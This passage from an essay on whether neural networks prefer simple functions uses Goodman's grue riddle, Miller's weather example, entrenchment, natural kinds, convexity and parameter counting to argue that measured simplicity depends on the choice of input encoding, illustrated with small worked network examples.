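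Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI as a theory is relative to the choice of computer. They add that extra exploration can reduce the problem, because an agent that sometimes deviates would discover that the threat is false. A network trained on a fixed dataset is closer to the prediction case, where more data does help.

### Using the network as the computer

If the aim is to explain one network's behavior, the network's own prior P over functions can determine how many bits to assign each function f. Levin proved in 1974 that, on a universal computer U, −log₂ P_U(s) equals the complexity of s up to a constant. By analogy, −log₂ P(f) measures how complex f is for the network. The theorem doesn't carry over, because a network is not a universal computer, but sampling random weights gives an estimate of −log₂ P(f).

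For the five-bit networks, the table 1001 repeated eight times had a probability below 3 × 10⁻⁸, so its complexity, measured as −log₂ P, is at least 25 bits. A patternless table would have 32 bits if all tables were equally likely. A single XOR reduces the repeated table to a function of one input bit, and selecting that XOR from the 20 possible ones takes only 4.3 bits. The complexity that the XOR adds for the network is the difference between the two functions' values of −log₂ P. Measuring it requires only the frequency of the single-bit function in the same sample, but if the repeated table never appears there, the result is a lower limit.

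This scale doesn't depend on an arbitrary choice of computer, and it automatically includes the effect of the encoding. But it can't support the claim that networks prefer simple functions, because on this scale a simple function is one that the network often computes.

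## Arguments for a privileged encoding: the grue problem

A complexity scale based on one network's prior can't show that networks are biased toward simple functions, and a scale based on a universal computer depends on the choice of computer. An encoding that was better than others for some independent reason would avoid both problems. Philosophers have looked for such a reason since Nelson Goodman published *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* in 1955, although Goodman was asking about prediction in general.

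### Goodman's argument

The definition of *grue* uses a chosen future date. A stone is grue if someone examines it before that date and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Swapping the two colors gives the definition of *bleen*.

Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore have the same number of confirming cases, but they make conflicting predictions about emeralds first examined after the date. Goodman accepted that people should predict green. His riddle is what makes "green" suitable for predictions, or *projectible*, when "grue" is not.

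Chart (1997), in *The New Riddle of Induction*, notes that grue is sometimes defined instead as "green before 2000, blue afterwards", and that some solutions work only for that version. In Goodman's original version, no stone ever changes color. The date on which someone first examines a stone is a fixed fact about it, like its weight.

Goodman answered the objection that the definition of "grue" mentions a date by arguing that this depends on which words one starts with. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would define a green stone as one that is grue if first examined before the date and bleen otherwise, so for them the definition of "green" mentions a date.

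Bits make the symmetry exact. Let c be 1 for green and 0 for blue, and let t be 0 for stones first examined before the date and 1 for the rest. If g is 1 for grue and 0 for bleen, then

g = c ⊕ t and c = g ⊕ t.

So changing (t, c) to (t, g) is the same kind of re-encoding as the XOR that swapped two tasks in the five-bit truth tables.

Richard Swinburne tried to break the symmetry by asking how people test for each property. A person can see that a stone is green without knowing the date, but needs the date to tell whether it is grue. The same is true of a camera, because it also responds to light. But a network that receives (t, g) can read grue from a single input and needs both inputs to work out the color. Swinburne's test therefore gives a good reason to record color, but one that depends on the physics of the measuring instrument.

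The symmetry between green and grue also depends on how much we translate. Suppose the data include the wavelength of the light that each stone reflects. Green stones reflect the same range of wavelengths before and after the date, but grue stones don't. To restore the symmetry, we would have to translate the wavelengths too, and then everything else connected with color. Once we had translated all of science, we might have two notations for the same facts, with nothing left to disagree about. This is a plausible answer to the riddle about emeralds, but it doesn't help with a network, because changing the notation changes what the network learns.

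### What two small networks predict

Suppose a machine must sort stones into two trays. The training stones are all early ones, and the green stones go in the left tray and the blue stones in the right.

| Stone | t | c | g | Tray in training | Prediction from (t, c) | Prediction from (t, g) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early green | 0 | 1 | 1 | Left | Left | Left |
| Early blue | 0 | 0 | 0 | Right | Right | Right |
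| Late green | 1 | 1 | 0 | None | Left | Right |
| Late blue | 1 | 0 | 1 | None | Right | Left |

The last two columns come from a network with no hidden layer. When it receives (t, c), it computes

wc + vt + b

and sends the stone left if the result is above zero. The gradient for v is the error multiplied by t, and t is 0 throughout training, so if v starts at zero it stays there. A late stone then gets the same output as an early stone of the same color. The calculation is identical for (t, g), with g in place of c. A late green stone has g = 0, just like an early blue one, so it goes right.

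Each network fits the training data perfectly with a rule that depends on one input bit, but the two networks disagree about every late stone. Neither could have learned the other's rule, because that rule is the XOR of its own two inputs.

With a hidden layer, a network can represent both rules. The first-layer weights on t still have a gradient of zero, so they keep their random starting values. If these values are small, the predictions for late stones are the same as in the table, but if they are large, the predictions may vary from seed to seed. Since the data gives these weights no opposing gradient, an L2 penalty shrinks them towards zero, which strengthens the preference for whichever bit the experimenter supplied.

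A network can also treat color and grue alike. If each of the four kinds of stone has its own one-hot vector, the two late kinds are like the unseen words YY and YZ in the two-letter experiment, so the network must, on average, give them the same rating. This means it has no bias towards green or grue, but it also can't sort late stones.

Supplying both bits gives a similar result. Suppose a network with no hidden layer receives t, c and g, all written as −1 and +1, and trains from zero weights on equally many green and blue stones. Since c and g are identical in training, they get equal weights. They are opposites for late stones, so their contributions cancel and the output favors neither answer. Doubling the scale of c makes the network classify late stones by color, because c then contributes four times as much as g.

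Inputs like g can occur by accident. If a software update swaps a camera's green and blue channels on 1 January, the recorded "green" bit is c before the update and the opposite of c afterwards, which makes it g. A network that learned to sort from the old recordings will put every new stone in the wrong tray. The mistake is easy to fix once someone knows about the update or has a few correctly sorted stones from after it. One late stone is enough to decide between the color rule and the grue rule, so a test set should include values of t missing from the training set.

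### Miller's weather

The philosopher David Miller showed in 1974 that translation can also change which of two false theories is closer to the truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents his example with three weather conditions: hot, rainy and windy. It then defines two new conditions. The weather is *Minnesotan* if it is hot exactly when it is rainy, and *Arizonan* if it is hot exactly when it is windy. In the example, the actual weather is hot, rainy and windy.

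| Theory | Hot, rainy, windy | Errors | Hot, Minnesotan, Arizonan | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot, rainy, windy (the truth) | 111 | 0 | 111 | 0 |
| Cold, rainy, windy | 011 | 1 | 000 | 3 |
| Cold, dry, windy | 001 | 2 | 010 | 2 |
| Cold, dry, still | 000 | 3 | 011 | 1 |

The theory that had one error now has three, and the other now has one instead of three. As with grue, the definitions also work in the other direction, since "rainy" can be defined as "either both hot and Minnesotan or neither".

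The number of errors is the Hamming distance from the truth, so the example also applies to sensitivity. Flipping the "Minnesotan" bit changes only whether it rains, and flipping the "Arizonan" bit changes only whether it is windy. But flipping "hot" with the other two new bits fixed changes all three old bits. Each kind of weather therefore keeps two of its three neighbors and gets a different third one. The function "rainy" has sensitivity 1 in the old encoding and 2 in the new one.

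The encoding also affects what evidence implies about which theory is closer to the truth. Suppose a forecaster learns only that it is raining. In the old encoding, "cold, rainy, windy" must then be closer to the truth than "cold, dry, windy", because the two theories differ only about rain. This doesn't follow in the new encoding, where "cold, dry, windy" is closer if the weather is hot, rainy and windy.

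Pavel Tichý replied that the two descriptions don't express the same possibilities. On this view, a possibility's neighbors are part of what it is. "Hot, rainy, windy" is next to "cold, rainy, windy", but their supposed translations, 111 and 000, are not next to each other, so at least one of the translations must be wrong. *Verisimilitude Vindicated* similarly treats closeness to the truth as relative to a system of basic concepts.

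The problem with this reply is that two teams could make the same observations, draw equivalent conclusions, and still end up at different distances from the truth, with no way to say which team's distance matters. The reply does describe neural networks well, though, because two encodings with different distances pose different problems for a network even when each can be translated into the other.

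The same reversal happens with measured quantities. Karl Popper used a recipe of Miller's in a published example where two theories predict the quantities p and q. The other two columns contain a = q − 2p and b = 2q − 3p.

| | p | q | a | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory 1 | 0.150 | 1.225 | 0.925 | 2.000 |
| Theory 2 | 0.100 | 1.000 | 0.800 | 1.700 |
| Truth | 0.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 2.000 |

Theory 2 is closer on both p and q, but theory 1 is closer on both a and b. Neither pair is more basic, because p = b − 2a and q = 2b − 3a.

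Knowing the measurement errors resolves this case. If d lists a theory's errors and Σ is the covariance matrix of the measurement errors, the quantity

dᵀΣ⁻¹d

doesn't change under any invertible linear map, provided one translates Σ as well. This is the squared distance after whitening by the measurement noise. If the measurements of p and q have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, theory 1 scores 7.3 and theory 2 scores 1, in both pairs of quantities. If it is the measurements of a and b that have such errors, theory 1 scores 0.6 and theory 2 scores 13. So there is a correct answer, but it depends on how the instruments work, which nobody can read off the algebra.

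### Entrenchment

Goodman's solution was to project the words with the better record of use in past predictions. People have made many predictions with "green" and its synonyms and hardly any with "grue", so "green" is better *entrenched*. Goodman didn't present this as proof that future emeralds will be green. He thought people justify rules of deduction by checking them against the inferences they accept, and that rules of induction need no other kind of justification.

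But a community that had always spoken of grue could use the same rule to predict that late emeralds will be blue, and the prediction would be justified by Goodman's standard. Its past predictions would have been as successful as those of a community that speaks of green. Entrenchment therefore explains which predictions people regard as reasonable, but gives no reason to expect one community to predict more accurately than the other.

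For a network, following this rule means using the encodings that people in a field already use. That is often sensible for tables of data, but it is much weaker as a general rule. For example, base 10 is by far the most entrenched number base, but Charton's networks computed greatest common divisors more accurately in base 420 than in base 10. An entrenched encoding is also a convenient default for comparing results, but so would an arbitrary one be if everyone used it.

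### Evolved similarity and natural kinds

W. V. Quine tried to explain why some words become entrenched. In his view, two green emeralds are more similar than a green one and a blue one, even if the latter two are both grue, and people expect similar things to behave alike. In a passage reproduced in Evolving Thoughts' *Evolution Quotes* (2012), Quine attributes the basic sense of similarity to natural selection, to the extent that this sense leads to successful predictions. Science then gradually replaces it with a theoretical standard, by which things are similar if they are "interchangeable parts of the cosmic machine".

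Natural selection can't have favored green over grue directly if the date is still in the future, because birds that looked for grue berries would so far have eaten exactly the same berries as birds that looked for green ones. A defender can answer that tracking grue requires a clock as well as an eye, and that useless clocks tend not to evolve. This answer is reasonable, but it again relies on the physics of eyes.

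Defining *natural kinds*, the groups that support predictions, in terms of similarity is also technically difficult. Quine considered a definition inspired by Rudolf Carnap, in which a set is a kind if each thing outside it is less similar to some member than the members are to one another. Goodman had objected that this admits the set of things that are red and round, red and wooden, or round and wooden, which is not what anyone means by a kind.

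If each of the three properties is encoded as one bit, Goodman's set is the majority function. Any two members differ in at most two bits, and every non-member differs from some member in all three, so the set satisfies the definition. Any set that contains exactly one of each pair of opposites, such as 110 and 001, also satisfies it. There are 16 such sets, including the red things and the things with an odd number of the three properties. A definition based on Hamming distance therefore makes a single bit and parity equally natural, even when the encoding is fixed.

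*Natural Kinds* (Hacking, 2007) discusses Goodman's more modest view that some kinds are relevant for one purpose and some for another, and that little more can be said in general. Biologists, for example, can classify animals by form and function or by evolutionary history. A network that predicts how fast an animal swims should probably be given body measurements, which put whales near large fish. For predicting inherited diseases, DNA is a better choice, and it puts whales near hippos. Similarity as people perceive it is a good guide when the labels are human judgments, such as which of two colors looks warmer.

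In *Notes on Quine's Natural Kinds* (1987), John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that successful AI requires solving some philosophical problems and evading others, and that the grue problem seems to be one to evade. An engineer can evade it by letting other people choose the inputs. This is harder for a researcher who wants to claim that a learned function is simple, because that claim depends on the choice of inputs.

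### Natural properties

David Lewis argued that the world itself distinguishes some properties from the rest. His *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983) treats a property as the class of all things that have it, in this or any other possible world. Every class is then a property, so grue is as much a property as green. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to David Lewis’s Metaphysics*, Lewis explains why this account isn't enough on its own, writing that "too much structure is no better than none." Any two things share infinitely many properties and differ in infinitely many others, so sharing properties doesn't make them similar.

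There are 65,536 possible classes of the numbers 0 to 15. For any two of the numbers, 16,384 classes contain both and 32,768 contain exactly one. If we encode each number with 65,536 bits, one for each class, any two codes differ in 32,768 bits, so all sixteen codes are equally far apart. A rotation-invariant network therefore treats them as it treats one-hot vectors. The encoding contains every possible feature, including "odd" and "at least 8", but it gives the network no basis for generalizing from one number to another.

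Similarity therefore requires a short list of features. Lewis's list consists of the *perfectly natural* properties, and other properties are natural to the extent that they have short definitions in terms of these. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties*, Lewis gave physics a central role in finding the list, and nobody should expect to have it before physics has a final theory.

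Until researchers know which features count, they can't estimate how close a theory is to the truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that evidence about causes might help identify them, and it does for grue. A green filter affects the light from early and late green stones in the same way, whereas a device that responds to grue needs a clock. Lewis had supported natural properties partly by showing how much they explain, including laws of nature and causation. *No Work For a Theory of Universals* casts doubt on this argument by developing versions of Lewis's accounts that don't need natural properties.

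Even a complete list of natural properties would not make the right input encoding obvious. The brightness of a pixel is much closer to basic physics than "has whiskers" is, yet "cat" is a far simpler function of whiskers than of pixels. Measuring naturalness by the length of a definition also requires choosing a language, just as Kolmogorov complexity does. Lewis answers that physics supplies the language, so at least nobody chooses it to suit a particular network or task.

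### Convex regions

Peter Gärdenfors used geometry instead of definitions to identify natural properties. In a *conceptual space*, each dimension is a quality such as brightness, and distance represents dissimilarity. A natural property is a *convex* region, meaning that anything between two of its members also belongs to it. Gärdenfors saw the problem of induction, like many problems in AI, as one of knowledge representation.

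Green is a convex region of the color circle. Grue also needs a time dimension, and it is not convex in the resulting space. A green stone first examined nine days before Goodman's date is grue, and so is a blue stone first examined one day after it. With green at 120° and blue at 240°, the straight path between these two points reaches a hue of 216° one day before the date. A stone at that point is not grue, because its hue is much closer to blue than to green.

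For bit strings, a point lies between two others if it is on a shortest path of single-bit flips from one to the other. In the encoding (t, c), the green stones are 01 and 11, which are neighbors, so they form a convex set. The grue stones are 01 and 10. Both 00 and 11 lie between them, so grue is not convex. In the encoding (t, g), the grue stones are 01 and 11 and the green stones are 01 and 10, so grue is convex and green is not. The convexity test is therefore reliable only if the encoding is well chosen.

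Gärdenfors can reply that the space is not arbitrary, because psychologists construct color spaces from people's judgments of similarity. Convexity is then a precise way to describe human concepts, but people who judged stones by grueness would produce a space in which grue was convex. Mormann (1993), in *Natural predicates and topological structures of conceptual spaces*, connects the problem with an old dispute about whether the geometry of physical space is a fact or a convention, and uses this to clarify entrenchment. Scholz (2023), in *Conceptual Spaces*, objects that convexity doesn't answer the larger question in Goodman's riddle, which is what justifies people's inferences.

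Convexity is also a strict standard. For strings of n bits, the convex sets are those that fix some bits and leave the rest free, so there are 3ⁿ nonempty ones. For three bits, that is 27 of the 255 nonempty sets, and the set picked out by the majority function is not one of them. Useful properties can also fail the test. An incubator is dangerous when it is too cold or too hot, and nurses rightly make predictions from this. But the dangerous temperatures do not form a convex set, because the safe ones lie between them.

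By this criterion, a good input encoding is one in which each label occupies one convex region or a few. One can check this by testing whether the points halfway between pairs of examples with the same label also have that label. A low complexity score in an encoding chosen this way is partly a result of the search for it, as it is with bins chosen by a decision tree.

### Efficient convergence

Oliver Schulte and Kevin Kelly looked for a reason to predict green that would not change under translation. They proposed judging a method by whether it is guaranteed to reach the truth eventually and by how many times its conclusion may have to change first.

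Suppose someone examines one emerald a day, and either all the emeralds are green or they are green up to some day n and blue from then on. The natural method is to conjecture "always green" until a blue emerald turns up, and then to conjecture that the switch happened that day. This requires changing the conjecture at most once.

Suppose a method is sure to find the truth eventually but, after seeing only green emeralds, predicts a switch to blue on some later day. If the emeralds stay green, the method must eventually change its prediction to "always green". A blue emerald can still appear after that and force a second change, so any such method can need at least two changes.

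This argument doesn't depend on vocabulary. If we translate everything into grue and bleen, "always green" becomes "grue until the date, then bleen", but the method that gives this answer still reverses its conclusion at most once. Kelly developed the approach into a general defense of Occam's razor, arguing that we should choose the simplest theory because this avoids unnecessary reversals, without claiming that the simplest theory is probably true.

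David Chart objected in 2000 that the result depends on the list of possibilities. If the definition of grue uses one fixed date, and the emeralds are either always grue or grue up to some day n and bleen from then on, the same reasoning favors "always grue", and a method that predicts green can need two changes. Both lists contain "always green" and "always grue", but they differ in the other possibilities. If "always green" and "always grue" are the only possibilities, either method needs at most one change, and the argument favors neither.

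Schulte replied that the analysis shows people what to believe once they have decided which possibilities to take seriously. That is a fair account, but it means the analysis moves Goodman's problem from the choice of words to the choice of possibilities. Someone designing an experiment on a network can use the same approach by listing the functions that might be correct before choosing an encoding. For stones, they would specify whether the sorting rule could change, and on which dates. The network may still not behave like the efficient method, because training depends on the inputs.

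### Counting parameters

Statisticians often prefer models with fewer adjustable parameters. Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober defended this practice with a theorem by Hirotugu Akaike, which leads to the score

log-likelihood of the data − k,

where k is the number of parameters and a higher score is better. Scott DeVito objected in 1997 that this number depends on how one describes the model, and compared the problem to grue. For example, a line y = a + bx has two parameters, but one can pack both into a single number by alternating their digits, so that 0.25 and 0.71 become 0.2751.

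Forster gave DeVito a convincing answer in 1999, arguing that "number of parameters" is a loose name for a quantity that doesn't depend on the language used to describe the model. In Akaike's theorem, k is the average amount by which fitting makes a model look better on the old data than it will be on new data. Packing two parameters into one doesn't change which lines are available, so it doesn't change how much a line can adapt to noise.

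This score doesn't help to choose between green and grue, however. Suppose one model sorts stones by c and another by g, each with its error rate as its only parameter. If 5 of 100 early stones are in the wrong tray, both models have a log-likelihood of about −19.9 and, after subtracting 1 for the parameter, a score of about −20.9. Translating the stones into the other encoding changes neither score.

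The encoding affects the comparison earlier, when a researcher chooses which models to compare. If the researcher considers only models that are linear in the inputs, they will include the color rule but not the grue rule when the inputs are (t, c), and the reverse when they are (t, g). A fair comparison of encodings requires translating the whole list of models along with the data. Even then, Akaike's theorem is about new data from the same source as the old. Here, that means more early stones, on which the two models always agree.
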